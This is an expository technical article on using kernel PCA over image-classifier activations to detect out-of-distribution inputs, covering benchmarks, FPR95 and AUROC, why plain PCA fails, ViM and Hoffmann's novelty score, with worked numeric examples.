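# Kernel PCA on network activations for out-of-distribution detection, and the choice of kernel

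## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs from a network's activations?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained neural network resembles the network's training data. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) is one way to do this. It takes the numbers an input produces inside the network, passes them through a non-linear function, and measures how well a subspace fitted to the training data can reproduce the result. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to image classifiers, and a longer paper with the same main title (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) developed it further.

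An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In practice, an image counts as OOD for a classifier if its correct label is not one of the training classes. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, so a picture of an apple is OOD for a network trained on it. A blurred picture of a bird is less clear-cut. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detectors, counts such images as in-distribution because the correct label is still one of the ten classes.

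### Confident answers far from the training data

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one over the known classes, leaving none for "something else". Exponentiation turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

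Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence occurs in a large family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate as α increases. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest therefore widens without limit. With two classes whose logits are 2α and α, the softmax probability of the first is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, under the mild condition that no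 two classes have the same linear part in a region.

Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Their experiments suggest that image classifiers are still overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 produced 99.9% confidence. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. The problem was milder with natural images. The network's average confidence was 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images.

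Hein and colleagues also proved that, by contrast, a classifier made of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training point, gives nearly uniform probabilities far from all the training points. Every bump is close to zero there, so the logits are nearly equal. Others have tried to get the same behaviour by modifying ordinary networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

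### Scores and thresholds

A post-hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged. It computes a scalar score S(x) from what the network produces for an input x and compares it with a threshold s. If S(x) is at least s, the detector accepts x as in-distribution; otherwise it flags x as OOD.

The score can use either the logits or the activations, the vector z of hidden-unit values just before the final classifying layer. This vector has 512 entries in the CIFAR-10 network from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) and 1,280 in a MobileNet that Fang and colleagues tested. The main reason to use the activations is that they can hold much more information than ten logits.

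Setting the threshold s requires only in-distribution data. One computes the scores of in-distribution images outside the training set and sets s to the value that 95% of them reach. A detector's other parameters are sometimes tuned on OOD data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tuned two parameters on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, which is impossible when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead tune on separate OOD images from categories that do not appear in the test. The choice of tuning data matters for kernel methods because a kernel usually has its own parameters.

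Four older scores serve as points of comparison for kernel PCA. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the winning class. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, with higher values for more familiar inputs. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is the distance from the activations to the closest class mean, measured in units of how much the training activations vary in each direction. Nearest-neighbour distance, as Sun and colleagues use it, is the distance to the k-th closest training point after scaling every activation vector to length one. (For the two distances a larger value means a less familiar input, so the detector uses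 the negative as its score.)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the maximum softmax probability unchanged but raises the energy score by that constant. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image of a house number. The two images have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates the two kinds of input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input.

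Suppose twenty in-distribution images have the scores 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five OOD images have the scores 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5. A threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images, which is 95%. It also accepts the OOD images at 4.5 and 9.5, two of the five, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one OOD image, in which the in-distribution image scores higher. The five OOD images have 20, 20, 19, 16 and 11 in-distribution images above them, which makes 86 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 86%.

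A random score, unrelated to the input, would have an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%, since a threshold that lets through 95% of one group would also let through 95% of the other. An FPR95 of 50% is therefore much better than chance.

The two measures can disagree, because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on the whole ordering. When Liu and colleagues moved from softmax probability to energy on one set of texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% while AUROC got worse, from 88.50% to 85.22%. Most papers in this area treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Their false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is therefore the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. That figure is not comparable with FPR95 as defined here, although AUROC is the same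 under either convention.

### The two image benchmarks

Fang and colleagues test on two standard benchmarks. Each takes one dataset as in-distribution and several unrelated ones as OOD.

The small benchmark has CIFAR-10 as its in-distribution data, with 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its OOD sets are SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surfaces and patterns), and three sets of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). The large benchmark uses ImageNet-1K, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Huang and Li (2021) assembled its four OOD sets in *MOS*: 10,000 images of 110 plant species from iNaturalist, 10,000 nature scenes from SUN, 10,000 scenes from Places, and all 5,640 images of Textures. They also found that maximum softmax probability detects OOD inputs less well when there are more classes. Its FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as they raised the number of ImageNet training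 classes from 50 to 1,000.

Both benchmarks have known flaws. Zhang and colleagues left out a resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. The way images are prepared can greatly affect results. One detector from Sun and colleagues had an FPR95 of 1.78% on the usual LSUN images and 21.52% on a harder variant, LSUN-FIX.

The problem is worse in the ImageNet benchmark. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, searched 400 random images from each of the common test sets for objects that belong to an ImageNet class. They found them in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Some of this overlap comes from the categories (Places has "hayfield", ImageNet has "hay"), and some is accidental, as when a picture labelled "striped" shows a zebra. A detector that correctly treated all of those Places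 images as familiar, and accepted them at the usual 95% rate, would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. Huang and Li report 49.54% there for their detector. A low FPR95 on Places therefore partly reflects familiar objects that the detector failed to recognise, and small differences between detectors on that set mean little.

The benchmarks also lean towards easy cases. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near OOD as images that differ from the training data only in what they depict, and far OOD as images that also differ visibly in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show single objects much as CIFAR-10 does. SVHN, Textures and Places365 count as far. The definition is hard to apply to ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues group its test sets by how hard they are for detectors. iNaturalist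 and Textures are therefore far, and the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO.

Their results for the four comparison scores show how this affects a ranking. The figures are AUROC percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
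| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

On ImageNet-1K, nearest-neighbour distance beats maximum softmax probability by about five points on far OOD but loses to it by about five on near OOD. Someone who tested only on far OOD would therefore choose the wrong score for near OOD. This matters for kernel PCA because Fang and colleagues derived their kernels from the nearest-neighbour detector.

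Some near sets are cleaner than SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the images. They built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Datasets can also be sorted into near and far by measurement instead of judgement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measure the distance between datasets with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, and sort them into near, mid and far. SVHN is in the mid group for CIFAR-10.

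### Principal component analysis

Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which points spread out most. For example, a toy network with two activations might give four training inputs the activation vectors (9, 9), (1, 1), (6, 4) and (4, 6).

Their mean μ is (5, 5). Subtracting it centres the points, which become (4, 4), (−4, −4), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary, alone and together. The average square of each centred coordinate is 8.5, and the average product of the two is 7.5, so the matrix has 8.5 on its diagonal and 7.5 off it. (Fang and colleagues add up the products without averaging. That multiplies the whole matrix by a constant and leaves the directions alone.)

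The leading directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. Here they are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction, so keeping only the first direction keeps 16 of the 17 units of variance. This share, 94%, is the explained-variance ratio. With hundreds of activations, we keep the top q directions, often choosing q so that the ratio passes a target.

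To score a new input, subtract μ from its activations, project the result onto the kept directions, and see what the projection has lost. If the columns of the matrix U_q are the kept directions, then the reconstruction error is

e(x) = ‖U_q U_qᵀ(z − μ) − (z − μ)‖.

An input with activations (8, 7) becomes (3, 2) after centring. Its projection onto the diagonal is (2.5, 2.5), which leaves an error of 0.71. An input at (8, 2) becomes (3, −3), which is at right angles to the diagonal, so its projection is (0, 0) and its error is its full length, 4.24. The training points have errors between 0 and 1.41. A threshold just above 1.41 accepts the first input and flags the second.

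The detector's score is S(x) = −e(x), so a higher score still means a more familiar input. This works if training activations lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension than the full space, and unfamiliar inputs produce activations far from it. The error measures only distance from the subspace. An input at (25, 25) is far beyond all four training points, but its error is zero because it lies on the diagonal. On real activations, plain PCA separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly, which is why Fang and colleagues turned to kernels.

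### Feature maps and kernels

A feature map Φ is a function that sends a point into another space, usually with more coordinates. The degree-2 polynomial map, for instance, takes a point with two coordinates to one with three:

Φ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁², √2·z₁z₂, z₂²).

A kernel k gives the inner product of two points after the map, k(z, z′) = Φ(z)·Φ(z′). For example, the map sends (1, 2) and (3, 1) to (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose inner product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The inner product of the original points is 3 + 2 = 5, and squaring it also gives 25. For this map k(z, z′) = (z·z′)² always holds, so one can work with inner products in the larger space without computing its coordinates. This is especially useful with kernels such as the Gaussian, whose feature map has infinitely many coordinates.

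If training activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a new input at the centre is far from all of them. Ordinary PCA still gives it the lowest possible reconstruction error, zero, because the centre is the mean of the training data. The input therefore looks at least as normal as any training point. Keeping both directions does not help, because every point in the plane then has zero error.

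We can instead apply the polynomial map before running PCA. The training points lie on the circle z₁² + z₂² = 1, so the first and third coordinates of each mapped point add up to 1. The mapped points therefore all lie in a plane, and two directions reproduce them exactly. The centre maps to (0, 0, 0), which is off that plane, so its reconstruction error is 0.71, compared with zero for the training data. Kernel PCA is PCA applied to Φ(z) instead of z.

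## Why does ordinary PCA on activations fail?

PCA can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs because a subspace fitted to the training activations should reconstruct them worse than familiar ones. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that reconstruction error was of little use for telling the two apart. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and kept 256 of the 2,048 possible directions, enough to preserve around 90% of the training signal. The errors on ImageNet overlapped heavily with those on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

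Fang and colleagues measured the failure, also with a ResNet-50. Averaged over the four OOD sets, plain PCA had an FPR95 of 84.41% and an AUROC of 57.46%, not far from the chance values of 95% and 50%. Textures raised the average AUROC. Plain PCA reached 87.77% on that set but only 52.01% on iNaturalist, 45.19% on Places and 44.86% on SUN, an average of 47% over those three.

An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. In about 55% of pairs of one ImageNet and one SUN image, the subspace reconstructs the SUN image better. Reversing the score would raise AUROC on SUN only to 55% and would lower it on Textures to 12%.

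Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of their Places sample, but these familiar images cannot explain an AUROC below 50%, because they should pull it towards 50%. If they scored exactly like ImageNet images, the remaining Places images would need an AUROC of about 38% to bring the total down to 45.19%, so something must be making the errors of unfamiliar inputs small.

### Short vectors leave small errors

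Guan and colleagues found a likely cause by splitting the reconstruction error into two factors:

e(x) = ‖z − μ‖ · sin θ.

The first factor is the length of the centred activation vector. The second depends on θ, the angle between that vector and its projection onto the subspace. The intuition behind PCA detection concerns only the angle, which was indeed typically larger on all four OOD sets than on ImageNet. But the centred vectors were also typically shorter on all four, which reduced the errors.

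A two-dimensional example shows how an OOD vector can look normal because it is short. Let the subspace be the first axis, and ignore centring. A normal activation vector (10, 1) has an error of 1, its distance from the axis. An OOD vector (2, 0.8) has an error of only 0.8, so it looks more normal. Yet it points 22° away from the axis, compared with 6° for the normal vector, and its error is smaller only because it is about a fifth as long.

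Centring complicates this a little, because a short vector need not be close to the training mean. Guan and colleagues therefore compared lengths before and after subtracting the mean. In both cases, ImageNet vectors tended to be longer than those of every OOD set.

They also estimated the average squared length after centring. ReLU units never output negative values, which skews the distribution of each activation, so they modelled the skew and took the extreme settings that would most favour longer OOD vectors. ImageNet still came out longest, with an average of at least 393. The OOD averages were at most 388 for Textures, 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN and 334 for Places. (The skew model seems unnecessary, since one can simply average the squared lengths, whatever their distribution.)

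These figures fit the detection results fairly well. Textures vectors are nearly as long as ImageNet vectors, and Textures is the only set on which PCA works. iNaturalist comes next in both length and AUROC, while SUN and Places have the shortest vectors and the lowest AUROCs. To produce the same error as ImageNet, SUN would need a share of squared length outside the subspace roughly 17% greater than ImageNet's, while Textures would need one only about 1% greater. Four datasets are not many, and the angles also differ between them, but length does predict the observed pattern.

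Guan and colleagues do not know why OOD activations vary less and leave the question to later work. The direction of the difference is also less well documented for CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues plot activation lengths for CIFAR-10, LSUN and Places365 and describe a clear imbalance, but do not state which group has longer activations.

### Is centring to blame?

In their longer paper, Fang and colleagues give a different explanation of how the difference in lengths makes PCA fail. PCA subtracts the training mean from every new input's activations, because the OOD mean isn't known in advance. If the lengths differ, the two means will usually differ too. They argue that centring OOD activations on the training mean therefore misplaces them and gives misleading projections.

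The offset is real, but on average it should make OOD inputs easier to detect. Let R be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector outside the subspace, and let μ_out be the mean of the OOD activations. Then, averaging over the OOD inputs,

average of ‖R(z − μ)‖² = average of ‖R(z − μ_out)‖² + ‖R(μ_out − μ)‖².

The left side is the average squared error of OOD inputs with ordinary centring. The first term on the right is their average squared error when centred on their own mean. The last term comes from the offset and cannot be negative, so ordinary centring either raises the average squared error or leaves it unchanged.

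Suppose the subspace is again the first axis, the training mean is (0, 0), and two OOD inputs have activations (3, 2.8) and (3, 3.2). Centred on the training mean, they have errors of 2.8 and 3.2. Centred on their own mean, (3, 3), both have an error of only 0.2. (The identity concerns averages. An offset can still shrink the errors of some individual inputs.)

Guan and colleagues' estimates of squared length already include the offset between the means, and the OOD vectors are still shorter. Fang and colleagues support their account by showing that scaling every activation vector to length one brings the CIFAR-10 and OOD means closer together and separates the errors better. But shrinking long vectors to length one reduces most distances, including the one between the means, and the simpler account also predicts better separation once length no longer matters. The imbalance in lengths therefore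 seems to explain why PCA fails, but centring does not seem to be the mechanism.

### Is the problem non-linearity?

In their first paper, Fang and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that familiar and unfamiliar activations are not linearly separable, meaning that no flat boundary divides them. A non-linear feature map could then separate them. Fang and colleagues repeat this in their conference slides, where they also say that Guan and colleagues did not explore why PCA fails. That is unfair, because Guan and colleagues' analysis of lengths and angles addresses that question.

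The evidence for inseparability is a pair of t-SNE plots. The two groups mix in the plot of the original activations and separate in the plot made after the feature map. However, t-SNE draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, distorting it to keep neighbouring points together where possible, so overlap in the plot does not rule out a flat boundary in the original 2,048 dimensions.

More importantly, linear separability is not enough to make the detector work, because PCA uses only training data and so doesn't learn a boundary between the groups. A straight line easily separates the vectors (10, 1) and (2, 0.8), but PCA still ranks them the wrong way round.

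Activations may still have curved structure that plain PCA would miss, as it would if the training points formed a circle. But the plots do not show that such structure causes the failure on ResNet-50. Dividing a vector by its length is a non-linear operation, so a non-linear map can succeed just by removing differences in length. In an appendix to the first paper, Fang and colleagues give the imbalance in lengths as the reason their simplest kernel works.

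### Dividing by length and multiplying by energy

Guan and colleagues repair the PCA score in two steps. They first divide the reconstruction error by the length of the activation vector before centring:

r(x) = e(x) / ‖z‖.

In the two-dimensional example, the normal vector (10, 1) now scores 0.10 and the OOD vector (2, 0.8) scores 0.37, so the OOD vector scores higher, as it should. Without centring, r is exactly the sine of the angle, but with centring it is only close to the sine, because the error is computed from the centred vector and then divided by the length of the uncentred one.

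On ResNet-50 this made errors typically smaller for ImageNet than for each of the four OOD sets, but Guan and colleagues still call the separation weak. Hence the second step, which multiplies 1 − r by another detector's score. With the energy score, the result is

D(x) = (1 − r(x)) · log Σ exp(logit),

where the sum runs over the classes and a higher D means a more familiar input. If the two example vectors both had an energy score of 10, the fused scores would be 9.0 and 6.3.

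Multiplication leaves no weight to tune, but it makes the result depend on where zero lies on the other score's scale. For example, adding 10 to every logit would leave the classifier's probabilities unchanged but raise every energy score, which would give r more influence over the ranking.

On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, combining the energy score with the corrected reconstruction error lowered average FPR95 from 58.41% to 49.50% and raised AUROC from 86.17% to 88.81%. About two thirds of the drop in FPR95 came from Textures, where PCA already worked, while FPR95 on Places fell only from 64.92% to 64.13%. The largest gain came with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score, and whose FPR95 fell from 31.43% to 18.66%. Guan and colleagues did not try combining energy with the undivided error, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from correcting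 for length and how much from combining two scores.

The results on small images are mixed. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, fusion slightly worsened the energy score's FPR95, from 24.71% to 25.19%, though AUROC improved by a point. The CIFAR-100 results in the supplement by Guan and colleagues vary much more. Adding the length-corrected error to ReAct on a ResNet-34 cut FPR95 from 43.10% to 24.80% on house numbers and from 53.31% to 35.80% on Textures. It raised FPR95 from 70.80% to 79.83% on Places365 and from 54.40% to 60.34% on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures of single objects look much like the training images. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data may not point far out of the subspace, in which case correcting for length would help little.

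### ViM: the residual as an extra class

A year earlier, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) had combined a PCA residual with the logits in another way, to recover information that the final layer discards. A ResNet-50's final layer maps 2,048 activations linearly to 1,000 logits, so activations can change along at least 1,048 dimensions without affecting any logit. Softmax and energy scores are computed from the logits alone, so they can't detect an input that is unusual only in those dimensions.

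ViM (Virtual-logit Matching) first moves the origin of the activation space. If the final layer has weights W and biases b, the new origin is o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Each logit for an activation z is then the inner product of z − o and that class's weights. ViM fits a subspace through o to the training activations and measures the length of the part of z − o that lies outside the subspace. This length, called the residual, is the PCA reconstruction error with o as the centre instead of the training mean.

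Wang and colleagues multiply the residual by a constant α to put it on the same scale as the logits. This constant is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average residual on the same images. They append the scaled residual to the logits as if it belonged to one more class, then apply the softmax. The probability of this virtual class is the OOD score.

Take a two-class network with logits 6 and 2 and α = 2. An input with a residual of 1 gets a virtual logit of 2, and the virtual class receives a probability of 1.8%. With a residual of 4 the virtual logit is 8 and the probability is 88%. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

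α · residual − log Σ exp(logit),

so ViM amounts to a scaled PCA error minus the energy score.

On BiT, a large convolutional network, the residual and energy scores complemented each other. The residual alone had a higher AUROC than energy on Textures (97.66% vs. 81.09%), but energy did better on iNaturalist (84.47% vs. 76.76%). Averaged over four OOD sets, AUROC was 78.48% for energy, 84.14% for the residual and 90.91% for ViM, which combines the two.

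ViM did much worse on the ResNet-50 that Guan and colleagues used. The table gives FPR95 in percent. Its plain PCA figures come from Fang and colleagues.

| OOD set | Plain PCA | Energy | ViM | Energy × (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.46 | 55.72 | 68.86 | 50.36 |
| SUN | 97.98 | 59.26 | 79.62 | 54.19 |
| Places | 97.99 | 64.92 | 83.81 | 64.13 |
| Textures | 46.22 | 53.72 | 14.95 | 29.33 |
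| Average | 84.41 | 58.41 | 61.81 | 49.50 |

ViM does better than energy on Textures and worse on the other three sets. We would expect this if short vectors are the problem, because ViM adds the residual without dividing by length. The version that divides by length does better than energy on all four sets, but the two methods also differ in their origin and in how they combine the scores.

PCA residuals do not fail on every network. Wang and colleagues tested the residual alone on six networks, and its average AUROC ranged from 84% to 93%. On ResNet-50d, a close relative of ResNet-50, it reached 87.01%, far above the energy score's 71.08%. Unlike Guan and colleagues, they moved the origin, kept 1,000 directions on the larger networks, and left out SUN and Places, which they considered full of images indistinguishable from in-distribution ones. No experiment separates the effects of these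 differences. But ViM also moves the origin and still does poorly on the ordinary ResNet-50, so the choice of origin is unlikely to be the whole explanation. How the network was trained may matter more.

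## How does kernel PCA turn activations into a score?

Ordinary PCA uses the covariance matrix of the training points, which has one row per coordinate. This matrix is easy to compute for 2,048 activations, but the Gaussian kernel's feature map gives each point infinitely many coordinates, so the matrix can't be written down. Kernel PCA, which Schölkopf, Smola and Müller described in 1998, finds the same principal directions from the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points. With n training points, this table has n rows, however many coordinates the mapped points have.

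### From the Gram matrix to directions

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training activations and Φ̄ the mean of the mapped points Φ(z₁), …, Φ(zₙ). Write Φ̃(z) = Φ(z) − Φ̄ for a mapped point after centring. The covariance matrix C is the average of Φ̃(zᵢ)Φ̃(zᵢ)ᵀ over the training points, so multiplying it by any vector v gives

Cv = (1/n) Σᵢ (Φ̃(zᵢ)·v) Φ̃(zᵢ).

The right side is a weighted sum of the centred training points. An eigenvector satisfies Cv = λv, so unless λ is zero, v must itself be a weighted sum of those points:

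v = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ̃(zᵢ).

This is the step that makes the method possible, because it replaces infinitely many unknown coordinates with n unknown weights. To find the weights, we put the sum into Cv = λv and take the inner product of both sides with each centred training point. Only inner products between training points remain. If K̃ is the table of those inner products, the centred Gram matrix, the equation becomes K̃²α = nλK̃α, and it holds whenever

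K̃α = nλα.

The weights for each direction form an eigenvector of K̃, and its eigenvalue is n times the variance of the mapped data along that direction.

Before projecting onto the eigenvector v, we scale it to length one. Its squared length is αᵀK̃α = nλ·αᵀα (Hoffmann, 2005). Let ℓ = nλ be the eigenvalue of K̃ and a the corresponding eigenvector with length one. Then the weights α = a/√ℓ give v length one.

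It remains to compute K̃ without ever computing Φ̄. Hoffmann does this by expanding the inner product (Φ(zᵢ) − Φ̄)·(Φ(zⱼ) − Φ̄) into four terms, each of which is a kernel value or an average of kernel values:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + m.

Here rᵢ is the average of row i of the original Gram matrix K, and m is the average of the whole table. The same expansion works for a new point z. Its centred inner product with training point i is

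k̃ᵢ(z) = k(zᵢ, z) − r(z) − rᵢ + m,

where r(z) is the average kernel value between z and the training points. The projection of the new point onto the direction v is then

c(z) = v·Φ̃(z) = (1/√ℓ) Σᵢ aᵢ k̃ᵢ(z).

Every term on the right-hand side comes from kernel values. The centred training points sum to zero, so n points give at most n − 1 directions.

### Hoffmann's novelty score

Projections alone do not give a detector, since they describe the part of a point that the subspace can reproduce. Hoffmann (2007), in *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, used the part that it cannot reproduce. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from a point to the subspace is its squared distance to the mean minus its squared projections onto the kept directions:

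e(z)² = ‖Φ̃(z)‖² − c₁(z)² − … − c_q(z)².

The first term also needs only kernel values:

‖Φ̃(z)‖² = k(z, z) − 2r(z) + m.

For example, if two training points have a Gaussian kernel value of 0.5, K has 0.5 off the diagonal and 1 on it, because each point has a kernel value of 1 with itself. Each row and the whole matrix average 0.75, so centring leaves 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. The centred matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, ℓ = 0.5, with the unit eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Dividing this eigenvector by √0.5 gives the weights (1, −1).

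Let k₁ and k₂ be the kernel values between a new point and the two training points. Its projection works out as k₁ − k₂, and its squared distance to the mean as 1.75 − k₁ − k₂. Keeping the single available component therefore gives

e(z)² = 1.75 − k₁ − k₂ − (k₁ − k₂)².

The midpoint is half as far from each training point as the training points are from each other. The squared distance is a quarter as large, so both kernel values are 0.5 to the power ¼, or 0.84. The table also includes a point outside the pair, on the same line, whose distance from the nearer training point equals the distance between the two training points.

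| New point | k₁ and k₂ | Squared distance to mean | Squared projection | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a training point | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| One gap beyond an end | 0.5 and 0.06 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Far away | 0 and 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

Ordinary PCA with one component would give every point on that line an error of zero, however distant. With the Gaussian kernel, the error rises as soon as a point leaves the neighbourhood of the training data, then levels off. Once all the kernel values are practically zero, the squared error is 1 + m, so a very distant point and an extremely distant one get the same score. This doesn't matter for a detector that only compares the score with a threshold. The bandwidth parameter γ determines how distant a point must be to count as far away.

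The squared distance to the mean, which has its own column, can also be used as a detector. It is the score we would get by keeping no components. Hoffmann (2005) points out that for kernels such as the Gaussian, k(z, z) is constant, so this distance depends on the new point only through its average kernel value with the training data. Ranking points by this distance is the same as ranking them by a Parzen density estimate, which places a bump on every training point and adds up the bumps. In the example, the midpoint is closer to the mean than the training points are (0.07 against 0.25), so this score ranks it as more normal. Subtracting the squared projection reverses the order, because the two training points differ from the mean only along the kept direction. The thesis already contains the full score under the heading *Cylindrical potential*, which refers to the cylinder formed by all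 points at a given distance from the subspace.

### How many components to keep

With two training points, there is only one component to keep. Suppose instead that there are three, equally spaced on a line, with a kernel value of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.06 between the ends. The centred Gram matrix now has two non-zero eigenvalues, 0.94 and 0.35. If we keep only the first component, the training points have squared errors of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.06. A new point halfway between two neighbours has a squared error of 0.10, so it looks about as normal as the training data.

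If we keep both components, all three training points have an error of exactly zero, and the new point has an error of 0.04. This is smaller than before but now larger than any training error, so a threshold based on the training errors would flag the new point even though it lies between two training points. Keeping every component causes the same problem with any number of training points, which is a good reason to set the threshold on in-distribution inputs outside the training set.

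Hoffmann's demonstration code, released alongside *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, sets the threshold from the number of training points that the user wants to fall outside the boundary. The user also supplies the data, the width of the Gaussian and the number of components. The boundary is useful only if the number of components is small enough for the training errors to vary.

*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* tests the score on two-dimensional point sets and two real datasets. The point sets include a spiral, a noisy sine wave and a combination of a ring, a line and a square, shapes that no flat subspace could follow. The real datasets are handwritten digits and breast-cancer cytology (measurements of cells). In the abstract, Hoffmann describes performance on all of them as "competitive". He applied kernel PCA to the data, not to activations from a trained network, so the tests left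 open whether a Gaussian kernel suits activations.

### No need for a pre-image

Ordinary PCA can reconstruct the activation vector z, since the projection of z is another vector of activations. In kernel PCA the projection lies in the mapped space, so turning it back into activations would require a pre-image, a vector z′ for which Φ(z′) equals the projection.

Often no activation vector maps exactly to the projected point. Under the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) = 1, so every mapped point has length one. In the two-point example, the midpoint projects onto the mean Φ̄, which has a squared length of 0.75, so no activation vector maps there. Finding a z′ whose mapped point comes close is a separate optimisation problem with its own errors.

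Some tasks, such as removing noise from an image, require a pre-image because the aim is to get a cleaned image back. *Kernel PCA and De-noising in feature spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) studies that use. A detector doesn't need a pre-image, because it needs only the distance between the mapped point and its projection, and Hoffmann's formula computes that distance in the mapped space from kernel values.

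Fang and colleagues nevertheless call the pre-image problem an obstacle to computing reconstruction errors with kernel functions, and propose their own formula to avoid it. They cite Hoffmann's article when discussing the bandwidth but do not use its error formula.

### The explicit-map route

If the feature map Φ has a finite number of coordinates M, we can get the score more directly by applying Φ to every activation vector and running ordinary PCA on the results, using their M × M covariance matrix. Both detectors in the first paper by Fang and colleagues work this way. CoP uses the cosine kernel, whose feature map divides each activation vector by its length. CoRP does the same division, then uses a Gaussian kernel, which it approximates with random cosine functions called random Fourier features.

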